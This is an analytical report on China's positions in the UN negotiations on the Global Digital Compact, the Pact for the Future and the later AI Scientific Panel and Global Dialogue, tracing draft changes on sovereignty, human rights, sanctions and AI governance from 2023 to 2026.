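# China's Positions on AI in the Global Digital Compact and Pact for the Future Negotiations

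## The Global Digital Compact and how states negotiated it

The Global Digital Compact is an agreement among the 193 member states of the United Nations on how to spread, use and govern digital technology. On 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted it by consensus during a New York meeting of world leaders called the Summit of the Future. It is the first annex to the Pact for the Future (General Assembly resolution 79/1), whose 56 actions range from ending poverty to reforming the Security Council. China negotiated both in its own name and through the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often negotiates as one, so it is harder to tell what China itself wanted.

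The Pact and the compact are political commitments and are not legally binding. De Campos Mello Grijns (2024) reported in *Democracy as the foundation for a Global Digital Compact* that, during the consultations, several governments asked to remove or reword terms that sounded legally binding. The wording still mattered because UN bodies need a mandate before they can start work. The compact gave them one for an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and both now exist.

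### Five objectives, with AI as the fifth

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* groups most of states' commitments under five objectives. The first is to close digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The others are to widen access to the digital economy, foster a safe and open digital space that respects human rights, advance compatible approaches to data governance, and enhance "international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity".

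The February 2024 outline, summarised in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, had four areas of commitment, the last of which was emerging technologies, including AI. The drafters then added an objective on the digital economy in response to delegations' comments, which moved AI from fourth to fifth. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, compared the later drafts and found that the third revision cut the words "and emerging technologies" from the fifth objective, leaving AI as its only subject.

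The preamble confines the whole compact to "the non-military domain". The second revision used the phrase in four passages about capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure, computing power and institutions). The third used it only once, at the front, where it applies to the whole text. Kiki Fong Lim noticed the change and asked, in a mailing-list thread started by Alexander (2024), whether "military" would include national security in general, or the use of soldiers against civil unrest. The compact contains no definition that settles this.

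The Pact covers military AI in its chapter on peace and security, not in the Compact. In Action 27, states agree to keep assessing the risks and opportunities of military uses of AI and to press ahead with existing talks on lethal autonomous weapons, but the action does not limit any weapon.

### How a consensus text comes about

Two ambassadors, called co-facilitators, draft a text of this kind. For the compact, they were Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia. Governments speak in meetings and submit written proposals. The co-facilitators decide what to include and circulate new drafts until nobody objects, and delegations do not vote on individual sentences. Companies, technical bodies and civil society groups had separate consultations but could not block anything.

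Consultations on the compact began in February 2024. Governments had until 8 March to send written contributions, and the co-facilitators issued the 13-page zero draft, the first full version, on 1 April. They planned to start reading it with delegations on 12 April. The Group of 77 and China asked for more time to consult capitals, and the first reading took place on 2 and 3 May, according to IISD (2024), a think tank that reports on UN negotiations. The first revision (Rev.1) followed on 15 May and the second (Rev.2) on 26 June, with section-by-section readings in between.

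### The opening positions of 5 April

The underlying disagreement, between multilateral and multistakeholder governance, is older than the compact. Under multilateral governance, states make the rules, ideally through the UN, while multistakeholder governance also includes companies, engineers, academics and civil society, as the running of the internet long has. China and Russia favour multilateral governance and tie it to digital sovereignty, the claim that each state may govern technology, data and online content within its borders. CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*, from a think tank firmly on the Western side, presents the negotiation as a contest between that claim and the rights-based standards of the United States and the European Union. This describes the dispute over the internet reasonably well, but it fits less well with what delegations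 told the co-facilitators about AI on 5 April, when they first responded to the zero draft.

Uganda spoke for the Group of 77 and China. In the written version of its statement, the G77 asked for the UN to have a leading role in AI governance and called the draft's proposals "a good basis". It wanted more transfer of technology to developing countries and found it unacceptable that the draft qualified such transfers with "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms". It would have liked the draft to mention unilateral coercive measures, the UN phrase for sanctions and similar restrictions imposed without Security Council approval. It added that any review of the compact should respect national sovereignty and the leadership of governments.

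The American and European speeches appear in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), a transcript of the session. The United States praised the draft's ambition but wanted the UN to strengthen existing agencies, such as the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. It said any recommendation for UN governance of AI should rest on rigorous analysis, stay within the mandates of existing bodies and avoid duplication. It also wanted existing UN processes to handle the follow-up. Its call for intellectual property safeguards is in tension with the Group's wish for freer technology transfer.

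The European Union put human rights first. On AI, it asked what the proposed actions would add at UN level, whether they were feasible, and what the new structures would cost. It suggested that other forums might be technically better equipped for some of the work, including capacity-building and standards, and suggested building on the Global Partnership on AI, a body outside the UN. It also wanted the principles to include a risk-based approach to AI.

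All sides wanted to avoid duplication. The Group, too, would consider new bodies only where they filled a gap or reinforced what already existed, and it cited the UN's shortage of cash. A delegation's concern about new institutions therefore does not reliably show which camp it belonged to. The camps disagreed over the burden of proof. The Group took UN leadership on AI as its starting point, while the United States and the European Union first wanted to know what the UN could do that others could not.

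States split into more than two camps. Surasky described clashes between the United States and China, between both of them and a European Union more inclined to restrict AI, and with developing countries that wanted it treated as a global good. He also reported clashes within the Group of 77 and China bloc.

### Two broken silences

By July the co-facilitators had finished their scheduled consultations and turned to the silence procedure. They send out a text with a deadline, and if no state objects in time, the text counts as agreed. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) explains that an objection, known as "breaking silence", sends only the disputed passages back to negotiation, not the whole document. The General Assembly first used the procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024).

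The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) is dated 11 July. Governments received the text a day later and had until 3 p.m. New York time on 16 July to object. That evening, Disspain's *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance* (2024), a message to an internet governance mailing list, named the objectors as the Group of 77, India, Russia, the United States, "CANZ" (Canada, Australia and New Zealand), the United Kingdom, "EC" and others. One reader asked whether "EC" meant the European Commission or Ecuador. Surasky's open-ended list includes the European Union, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. In DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), the internet governance scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter counted more than ten states, including the United States and Russia, alongside the EU and the Group of 77. He gives the deadline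 as 17 July, a day later than the other accounts.

None of these accounts mentions China, and no official list confirms them. The Group's objection presumably covered China, which habitually aligns itself with the bloc. But India appears alongside the Group as a separate objector, so members could also lodge their own objections. China may have done so and been included among the "others", but there is no evidence that it did.

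By de Campos Mello Grijns's count, the objections reopened 35 paragraphs, including some of the principles and objectives. Surasky lists the AI paragraphs (49 to 56) among those in serious dispute, along with those on internet governance and follow-up. Kleinwächter reports that Western critics disliked the chapters on data, AI and follow-up because of the new institutions and processes in them. Later changes to the AI chapter may therefore reflect Western objections rather than China's influence.

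Talks resumed in mid-August among states only, except for one session on 22 August at which outside groups could read short statements. Rev.4 was dated 27 August, and the new deadline was two days later. States broke silence again. In DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), Kleinwächter names Russia and the Group of 77 members India, Eritrea and Iran. They objected mainly to the references to human rights and to the condemnation of internet shutdowns. Again he does not mention China, but he introduces the list with "including", so it may not be complete.

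States also broke silence on the Pact in early September, as IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024) reported, and kept negotiating almost until the leaders arrived. At the summit, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact. The Republic of the Congo, on behalf of the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions (IISD, 2024). ABC News' *UN nations endorse a 'Pact of the Future'* lists Iran, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Sudan and Syria as the six states that sided with Russia. China was not among them. CEPA names Russia and Argentina, but not China, as the states that dissociated themselves from the compact after its adoption.

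### What counts as evidence of China's position

China's own papers and speeches are the most reliable evidence of what it was willing to ask for under its own name, and they sometimes show how that differed from the bloc's position. On 5 April, China aligned itself with Uganda's statement and then added its own remarks, including that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, arguably a stronger claim than the "leading role" in the Group's text. Public statements are a weaker guide to priorities, since a government can ask for many things and care about only a few of them.

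A bloc statement is weaker evidence of China's own position. It shows what China was willing to endorse jointly, but not whether China proposed a given line or cared whether it stayed in. Members also had views that the joint text left out. India aligned itself with the same statement that morning, then complained in its own name that the draft took too little account of data sovereignty.

Leaked negotiating documents reveal more of the bargaining because they link proposed wording to the delegation that proposed it. Devex's *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet* draws on such documents and reports that China pressed for national sovereignty and security, sought access to advanced Western technology and tried to weaken human rights protections for civil society. Leaked documents are the best indication of what China tried to change in private, but they don't establish whether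 it fought for each amendment or traded it away in the last week. Readers also see only what the leaker passed on and the journalist chose to print.

Comparing drafts shows how the wording changed, but not which government caused the change. Without a dated proposal from China in similar words, there is too little evidence to call Chinese influence even likely. In Rev.3, for example, states promised to refrain from internet shutdowns and to keep any restriction on access within international law, including the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality. By Rev.4, as DNSRF noted, a reference to national legislation had replaced those principles. The adopted text has only the promise to refrain from shutdowns and from measures that target internet access. The reference to national legislation is consistent with China's views on sovereignty, but the governments on record as objecting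 to the shutdown language are India, Eritrea, Iran and Russia. The co-facilitators, who wrote every version, did not publish their reasons.

The session transcripts also need care, because Digital Watch produces them by machine from the recordings and warns that it cannot guarantee their accuracy. The transcript of the Group's statement of 5 April can be checked against the written text, and most of it matches closely. But where the written text says that states should "only" discuss new mechanisms if these fill gaps or reinforce existing arrangements, the transcript has "already", which turns a condition into something close to an endorsement. Without written texts for comparison, the transcripts of the American, European and Chinese speeches that day can support a paraphrase, but not an argument that depends on a single word.

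## China's written submission and proposed amendments, 2023 to 2024

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023) ten months before the zero draft. China almost certainly wrote it for the compact, although the English text never mentions the compact. In the United Nations' *6th Digital China Summit*, a UN speaker listed themes for the compact and invited China to contribute. Five of the paper's seven headings match those themes. Chinese diplomats drew on the paper when consultations opened in February 2024. China IGF, a forum of the Chinese internet community, sent the UN a separate contribution under similar headings, but that contribution is not the government's position.

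### The 2023 position paper

The paper is based on four principles: unity and cooperation, a focus on development, fairness and justice, and effective governance. Under unity, China objects to drawing ideological lines and forming rival blocs in technology. Under development, it asks states to respect each other's cyber sovereignty and not to define security so broadly that they hold back other countries' legitimate growth. Under fairness, it opposes technological monopoly and unilateral coercive measures. Under governance, it wants member states to write the rules under UN auspices, while companies, engineers and civil society play a part "commensurate with their roles and responsibilities". In the introduction, China accuses a "certain country", plainly the United States, of using technology and trade as weapons.

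China then makes seven proposals, on internet access, fragmentation of the internet, data, human rights online, accountability for harmful content, AI, and digital public goods (open software, data and standards that anyone may reuse). It proposes, for example, that no state should obtain data held in another country through a company without that country's permission, and that suppliers should not build backdoors into their products. China's claim of sovereignty over the digital domain unexpectedly appears under digital public goods, and it covers infrastructure as well as data and online activity.

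Much of China's AI proposal resembles European regulation. China wants governments to require that developers keep AI "always under the control of humans", hold back technology that could do serious harm if released too early, reduce bias, and make systems explainable and traceable. It also wants governments to evaluate products before use, prohibit unlawful applications, and set up early warning, emergency procedures and compensation. The proposal calls for "tiered and categorized management", which means sorting systems into classes and regulating each accordingly. This is close to the risk-based approach that the European Union requested on 5 April 2024 and the co-facilitators wrote into Rev.1.

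Rev.1 also added "effective human oversight". This fits China's demand for human control, but Armenia had also asked for human-controlled AI at the April meeting, so the addition can't be attributed to China.

The proposal leaves the rules to each government more than European practice does. States would set up ethics reviews "suited to their national conditions" and stage of AI development, and no one outside the country would judge whether those reviews were adequate. The paper also calls for a common international framework and standards for AI, but China does not explain what happens when a national review conflicts with a common standard.

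China also asks states not to form "exclusive groups to maliciously obstruct other countries' technological development". This is clearly aimed at the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China. The compact contains no such clause.

In October 2023 China issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, which kept the 2023 paper's balance between development and security and added support for UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. China (2025) filed the same text with the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, so the initiative was still its standard statement two years later.

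### Two speeches

China's speech of 12 February 2024 lasted under three minutes. Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders (2024)* (2024) has only a machine-generated summary of it. According to that summary, China supported the right to development alongside other human rights, wanted humans to stay in charge of AI, and offered its AI initiative as a possible basis for international rules. It also asked the UN to better coordinate its existing digital work to avoid duplication.

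The compact's zero draft was available by 5 April. In its response, as transcribed by Digital Watch, China wanted the principles to highlight the right to development and promote a non-discriminatory environment for digital growth, "including by opposing UCMs" (unilateral coercive measures). It said that data should flow freely but in an orderly way and in line with national laws, and that developing countries should have full and equal access to AI. It also wanted any follow-up to respect national sovereignty, with member states in charge and decisions made by consensus.

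China said less in the speech about what it wanted to remove. It did not object to the draft's human rights section or request action against information that threatens the state, but it did both in its written amendments. The co-facilitators also visited China that month, according to Zambia's Mission to the UN (*Global Digital Compact Co-facilitators visited China in April 2024*, 2024), which gave Beijing a chance to press its case in person. The visit alone is not evidence that the text changed as a result.

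### The leaked amendments

On 21 May 2024, Devex reported on a 76-page compilation of governments' amendments to the draft. The article wrongly names Rwanda as one of the two co-facilitators. Rwanda's ambassador held the post in January 2023, when Cuba addressed him in the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2023), but by February 2024 Uganda was addressing Zambia's ambassador in the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024).

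China had mostly copied its proposals from its own paper. For example, it proposed that the compact recognise development as the "primary and basic human right", the phrase it had used in 2023. The ranking matters because a government that puts development first can defend limits on speech or privacy as necessary for growth. In the paper, China argues that wider digital development lets more people share the benefits. In February, if the machine summary is right, it had placed development alongside the other rights rather than above them.

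The zero draft named civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights, but not the right to development. The co-facilitators added that right in Rev.1, along with the rights of the child and a right to participation, and it remained in Rev.2, Rev.3 and the adopted compact (*Annex I*). China therefore got the right to development included, but the compact did not place it above other rights, since the same clause says that states must respect, protect and promote all human rights. Many other developing countries support the right to development, and their support may well have been the reason for the change.

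On sanctions, China's 2024 amendment repeated almost word for word its 2023 sentence opposing the abuse of unilateral coercive measures that undermine other states' digital economies "or pose" systemic violations of human rights. The amendment strengthened the sentence by changing "or pose" to "which poses". Under the new wording, a measure that undermined another state's digital economy would itself count as a systemic human rights violation.

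None of this reached the compact. Unilateral coercive measures do not appear in Rev.1, Rev.2, Rev.3 or the adopted text, even though the Group of 77 and China had also complained that the zero draft left them out. In parallel talks on a draft resolution that China was sponsoring, the United States said it would oppose any language challenging its right to impose sanctions. Such an objection is hard to overcome when a text needs consensus, however many states are on the other side.

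A milder version of the demand had more success. In the 2023 paper and again on 5 April, China asked for an "open, inclusive, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for digital development. The Group asked for nearly the same thing, without "just" and in a slightly different order. In Rev.1, states promised to foster an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory digital environment for all", which is closer to the Group's wording than to China's. The Group may have taken the phrase from China, but the drafts don't show whether it did.

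In Rev.2 the co-facilitators also narrowed the promise by tying it to helping small businesses "access and compete in the digital economy". China had wanted to use the clause against technology restrictions between states, but the revised version reads mainly as support for small firms.

The closest textual match with the 2023 paper is in a clause that Devex does not list among the amendments. Rev.3 added a commitment to "maintain stable and resilient supply chains of global digital products and services". The 2023 paper asks states to maintain an "open, secure and stable supply chain of global digital products and services". The last six words are identical, and neither the zero draft nor the first two revisions had a comparable commitment. The phrase likely came from China, though another delegation could have proposed it. The clause survived to adoption, but without the paper's "open"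 and "secure". "Open" mattered most to a country facing export controls, whereas a government can make its own supply chain more "resilient" by buying less from China.

### National security and human rights

The zero draft committed governments to "urgently eliminate and prevent" a list of online harms, including hate speech, disinformation, cybercrime and the sexual abuse of children. China kept "eliminate and prevent" and proposed adding to the list "the dissemination of information that endangers national security", along with the promotion of terrorism, separatism and extremism. The 2023 paper has a longer list, which includes subversion, threats to state unity and rumours that disturb "the economic and social order".

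Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told Devex that security was important, but that governments should not be able to use it as "a pretext for violations of human rights online or offline". Devex noted that China had used similar language to justify mass abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The Chinese mission did not respond to Devex's request for comment. In its 2023 paper, China accepts that states should respect their citizens' rights and freedoms online, but argues that states are entitled to regulate online information to prevent violations of those rights, incitement to violence or discrimination, and threats to public order or national security.

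Both sides accept that a state may sometimes act against dangerous content, but they disagree about who decides what is dangerous. China leaves this to each government. Its paper doesn't require restrictions to be necessary or proportionate, the tests that the drafts applied to limits on internet access. The critics have the better argument here, because without such tests "separatism" can cover a peaceful campaign for autonomy, or an article about one.

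The co-facilitators did not adopt the amendment. In Rev.1 they changed the verbs to "prevent and address" and removed cybercrime from the list. In Rev.2 they added a commitment not to restrict "the free flow of information and ideas" in ways that breach international law. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) lists this commitment among the notable new elements. It is nearly the opposite of what China had asked for, although it still leaves room for restrictions that a government considers lawful.

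Another passage briefly moved closer to China's position. In Rev.2, states promised to address "unlawful and harmful content", and the word "unlawful" could have let national law determine which content was covered. By Rev.3, the promise covered content "that causes harm to individuals", which leaves out harm to the state.

China had also asked states to refrain from "politicizing human rights issues" and from challenging each other's "judicial sovereignty" on the pretext of protecting rights online. This request also came from the 2023 paper, and the co-facilitators left it out of every revision.

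### The human rights advisory service

In the zero draft, states asked the Secretary-General to propose a UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service. The service would give practical guidance on human rights and technology to any government, company or other body that sought it. China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Syria and Saudi Arabia proposed deleting the request to the Secretary-General. Japan did too, while the United States was open to the idea.

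The table shows what became of the service. OHCHR is the UN's human rights office.

| Text | What states do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | "Request" a proposal to establish the service, for the General Assembly to consider | Not stated |
| Rev.1, 15 May | "Support" the Secretary-General's call for the service, within OHCHR | Voluntary contributions |
| Rev.2, 26 June | "Take note of" OHCHR's efforts, including setting up the service | Existing resources |
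| Rev.3, 11 July, and adopted text | "Acknowledge" OHCHR's efforts to give advice through "an advisory service" | Existing and voluntary resources |

Each revision weakened the text on the service, though not always in the same way. The verb in Rev.1 is arguably more supportive than in the zero draft, since states back the service outright instead of only asking for a proposal. But Rev.1 removed the General Assembly's role, and with it the prospect of the service having its own mandate. Rev.2 weakened the text most, because states now only noted what OHCHR was already doing, and OHCHR had to fund it from its existing budget. Rev.3 restored voluntary funding but dropped the service's official name and the word "establishment".

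China sought to delete the mention of OHCHR's advisory service, but the compact still includes it, and OHCHR can still offer advice. However, the service lost the political weight that a formal request from 193 states would have given it.

It is hard to say whose objections caused this. Japan had told the April meeting that states should see what existing institutions could do before creating new ones, especially while the UN was short of cash. An insistence on existing resources fits that argument at least as well as it fits Chinese hostility to outside scrutiny on human rights. Devex gives no reason for China's proposed deletion. China's complaint about states that interfere "under the excuse of protecting online human rights" suggests one, but Japan could want the same words removed without sharing that view.

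### Sovereignty in the text, and the vote

The co-facilitators did not write sovereignty, China's central term, into the commitments of any draft from April to July. The closest commitment was to implement the compact while "respecting national policies and priorities". That phrase was already in the United Nations zero draft, so it does not show that China's later amendments worked. From Rev.2 onwards, the list of principles opens with the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, which include the sovereign equality of states. Governments can cite that reference to read sovereignty into the compact.

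The wording on internet governance moved away from China's position. In Rev.2, states reaffirmed "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches". Rev.3 dropped "multilateral" from that passage and changed the description of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to all groups, to "the primary multistakeholder platform" for such discussions. CEPA argued that Russia and China had succeeded in imposing a shift towards state-centric control, on the grounds that the compact acknowledges a role for the General Assembly. That seems overstated. A role for the Assembly does favour governments, but the passages on the internet itself don't show such a shift.

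Russia proposed a final amendment to the Pact on the day of adoption. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) calls this a last-minute attempt to derail adoption and names Belarus and North Korea among its sponsors. The Assembly passed an African motion not to consider the amendment.

China did not join Russia and the six other states that opposed the motion. Only 165 of the UN's 193 members voted or abstained, so China could have supported the motion, abstained or not voted at all. The press reports that name the seven opponents do not show which it did. An abstention would have signalled some sympathy for the amendment, unlike a vote for the motion.

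The next day, 23 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that "China welcomes the adoption of the GDC at the UN", the state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reported. China still welcomed the compact although it did not include China's language on sanctions and national security.

### What China means by digital sovereignty in 2026

China raised sovereignty again, with a different emphasis, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026).

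Two weeks later, China raised the same idea in New York at the first full meeting of a new UN forum on digital technology and international security. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) says that countries may choose their own path of AI development and their own "AI technologies, products, and services".

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented this as a new principle. Its *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) describes it as a step beyond cyber sovereignty, and Lin Jian used nearly the same wording in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Releasing the Position Paper* (2026). Cyber sovereignty was already well established. China had issued a paper on it in December 2021, which CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*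 reproduces.

Cyber sovereignty concerned control at home, while the 2026 definition concerns what a country may buy from abroad. It suits governments that want Chinese models or equipment and are under American pressure to refuse them. The definition departs less from China's earlier position than the ministry suggests. In 2023 China had already claimed a right for states to choose their own digital path, and had asked them to let companies choose technology on business grounds. The 2026 definition made the choice of supplier a right of states, under the name of sovereignty.

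China lists the compact among the sources of "international consensus" behind the 2026 paper, although the compact made no commitment on digital sovereignty. The paper also omits two themes China pushed in 2024. It does not mention human rights, even the right to development, or use the phrase "unilateral coercive measures". China still complains about technology controls, but it now objects to "over-securitization", monopoly and the deliberate cutting of supply chains. It again asks that those chains stay "open, secure and stable", restoring the two words missing from the compact.

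## China and the UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

In April 2024 China asked for the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance. That could mean that AI rules should come only from the UN, or that the UN should connect the work of many bodies. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, take the weaker meaning in a Chinese article whose title translates as *The Global AI Governance Process with the UN as the "Main Channel"*. They define a main channel as one that connects existing bodies and aligns their norms through willing cooperation, without exclusive authority. They place it between a leader that can compel others and a coordinator with only technical tasks.

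The definition is the two scholars' own and not official policy, but China does use the phrase officially. According to the scholars, it began doing so after President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. China then included the phrase in the Shanghai Declaration of 2024 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, both issued at the World AI Conference, which it holds annually in Shanghai.

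### From a "central" to an "important" role

The co-facilitators never used "main channel" in the compact's AI chapter. Their closest wording was in the zero draft, where states recognised the "central role of the UN" in supporting international AI governance. The role became "vital" in Rev.1, "critical" in Rev.2 and "important" in Rev.3, and "important" remained in the adopted text.

The list of the UN's tasks grew even as the adjective describing its role weakened. In the zero draft the UN would support AI governance, and by Rev.3 it would also enable and shape it. For a government that wants the UN to write rules, "shaping" is arguably more useful than "central". But in the same paragraph of Rev.3, states call for a multistakeholder approach, and in the next they promise to "complement" international, regional and national efforts. The compact therefore makes the UN one channel among several,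 which is less than China asked for even on the Fudan definition.

The Panel and the Dialogue changed more than the description of the UN's role did.

| Text | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Reports every six months, early warnings where necessary, help with common definitions and methods | Annual meeting of experts from companies, academia, civil society and government AI safety institutes |
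| Rev.1, 15 May | Covers other emerging technologies too; no timetable for reports; no early warnings | "International Contact Group" of government experts, meeting annually alongside UN events |
| Rev.2, 26 June | AI only; balanced geographic representation; annual reports; no common definitions | Annual dialogue among member states, with input from others |
| Rev.3, 11 July | "Within the United Nations"; no timetable for reports | "Within the United Nations"; governments and all stakeholders, alongside existing UN meetings; no longer described as annual |

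The adopted text is close to Rev.3 on both bodies.

Several of these changes suited China. In the zero draft, the Dialogue was not under UN auspices, and it was meant to promote standards developed through "national AI Safety Summits", which had begun in Britain in 2023, outside the UN. In Rev.1, the co-facilitators put the Dialogue under UN auspices and dropped the reference to the summits. Balanced geographic representation on the Panel also fits China's argument that developing countries need a larger say, though the rest of the Group of 77 wanted that too.

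Other changes went against China's stated aims. In its 2023 position paper, China had asked for a common international framework and standards for AI. Rev.2 removed the Panel's work on common definitions, and Rev.3 reduced a promise to support interoperable "norms, safety standards as well as risk management" to sharing best practices and promoting common understanding. Rev.2 came closest to China's preference for multilateral governance by describing the Dialogue as a meeting of member states, but the co-facilitators opened it to everyone else two weeks later.

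None of these changes can be traced to China. Digital Watch listed the main differences between Rev.1 and Rev.2, including a switch from promoting "scientific consensus" to "scientific understanding", but did not link any of them to a government. Holding the Dialogue alongside existing conferences saves money, and the European Union and the Group of 77 had both brought up costs in April.

China does not appear to have published a position on the Panel in 2024. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian welcomed the compact and said China had "played an important role" in its adoption. CGTN also reported him as calling the compact's measures, including the Dialogue, "consistent with" the requirements of China's own initiatives, but did not report him mentioning the Panel. His remarks show that China was content with the Dialogue, but not that it had designed any part of it.

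### Who should control the Panel

In the compact, states left the design of the panel and the dialogue to a second negotiation, which the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led from January 2025. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists three rounds of consultations, a zero draft on 19 March and four revisions, the last on 17 July.

Iraq set out the G77's position in February. The group wanted a Panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Government representatives would form its plenary, states would elect its bureau, and independent scientists would do the research in working groups. The group also wanted the Panel to be able to commission new studies, especially on gaps that affect developing countries. It proposed two tracks for the Dialogue. In the first, governments would discuss regulation, voluntary commitments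 and standards. In the second, companies, academics and civil society would discuss technical and ethical questions.

In the IPCC, governments approve the summary of each major report line by line. The Group did not ask for that power in its February statement, but a plenary of governments could easily have claimed it. The best argument for line-by-line approval is that states are more likely to act on findings they have accepted. But a government could use it to soften a finding that embarrassed it or its companies. The process is also slow, and the Group wanted annual reports and quarterly digests on a technology that changes from month to month.

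In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, the co-facilitators proposed a different model, with a Panel of independent experts and a selection committee to oversee nominations. The Dialogue would have "connected" tracks for governments and others, and would look for ways to combine existing UN meetings on AI.

The G77 answered on 14 March that it "strongly rejects" the selection committee, since states would elect the bureau themselves. It also rejected connected tracks, arguing that governments should lead on policy while others provide "technical and ethical insights". It opposed using the Dialogue to merge other meetings and opposed a high-level review of either body. It did not want the Dialogue to change location every year, because that would make it harder for developing countries to attend.

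Much of this fits China's preference for rule-making by states, but it is still a bloc position. China's clearest statement of its own during these months came on 6 May, when its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that China would support the UN's "central role" in AI governance (China Daily, 2025). That statement is compatible with either an IPCC-style Panel or an independent one. China may have been more specific in the closed negotiations, but there seems to be no public record of it.

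By June the argument over control had narrowed to how the Panel's members would be appointed. Under the second revision, which the United Nations (2025) issued on 4 June, the Secretary-General would run an open call and recommend "a closed list of forty members" to the General Assembly, which would appoint them. States would make the final decision, but only on people the Secretary-General had chosen.

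### The non-military limit

The compact already applied only to the non-military domain, but it was less clear whether this barred the Panel from studying, for example, a civilian model that an army could also use. In the third revision of the terms of reference, which the United Nations (2025) published on 24 June, the limit covered the resolution itself, which "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. The fourth revision, which the United Nations (2025) issued on 17 July, extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue".

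That wording stayed in the adopted text. It keeps the two bodies from discussing military AI even if their members want to, but it doesn't settle how to treat civilian systems that have military uses. The drafts do not show who asked for the change. The Group may have asked for it, since it had insisted in March that both bodies focus on sustainable development, but the major military powers also had obvious reasons to want it.

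Jiang and Jiang, who otherwise strongly support the UN process and China's part in it, are uneasy about the limit. They accept that it is easier to build agreement on civilian AI first, but warn that if the UN goes no further, a minimal consensus could make global governance shallow and less effective.

### What resolution 79/325 settled

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under these terms, the Panel has 40 members who serve three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after a published open call, giving "due consideration" to nominations from member states, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible.

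The Group did not get its central demand, since governments have no plenary on the Panel and the members elect their own co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The Panel also cannot commission the new research the Group had wanted. It assesses existing studies and produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it may add shorter thematic briefs. The Group did succeed in removing the selection committee, and states keep some contact with the Panel because its co-chairs meet with the Assembly up to twice a year.

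The Dialogue lasts no more than two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York, despite the Group's objection to moving it. It has a single plenary for all participants, with a high-level segment for governments, instead of two separate tracks. Its two co-chairs write a summary, so states do not negotiate a text each year. However, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into the review of the compact during the Assembly session that begins that September. At the review, states may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue under these terms.

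Both bodies depend on the UN's existing resources and voluntary donations, which is a thin basis for a main channel. Neither can make rules.

Speaking for the G77, Iraq welcomed the result but said the Group's flexibility should not be mistaken for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities. It put capacity-building first, ahead of a meaningful role in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and a strong intergovernmental framework. According to the United Nations meeting summary *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union said it had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's multistakeholder nature, both of which it secured. The summary does not mention a separate statement by China.

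### China's support for the new bodies

The UN launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres used a phrase close to China's when he called the UN "the world's principal venue" for collective attention to AI, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*. The United States had opposed all multilateral AI governance at a Security Council debate the day before the launch, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

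Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu represented China. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), he called the resolution "a significant step forward" and repeated that China supports the UN as the main channel. He wanted countries to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and gradually build a global framework with broad consensus. He also warned against defining national security too broadly and against making AI "an instrument of hegemony". With these warnings he repeated China's complaint about American technology controls, but without using the term "unilateral coercive measures".

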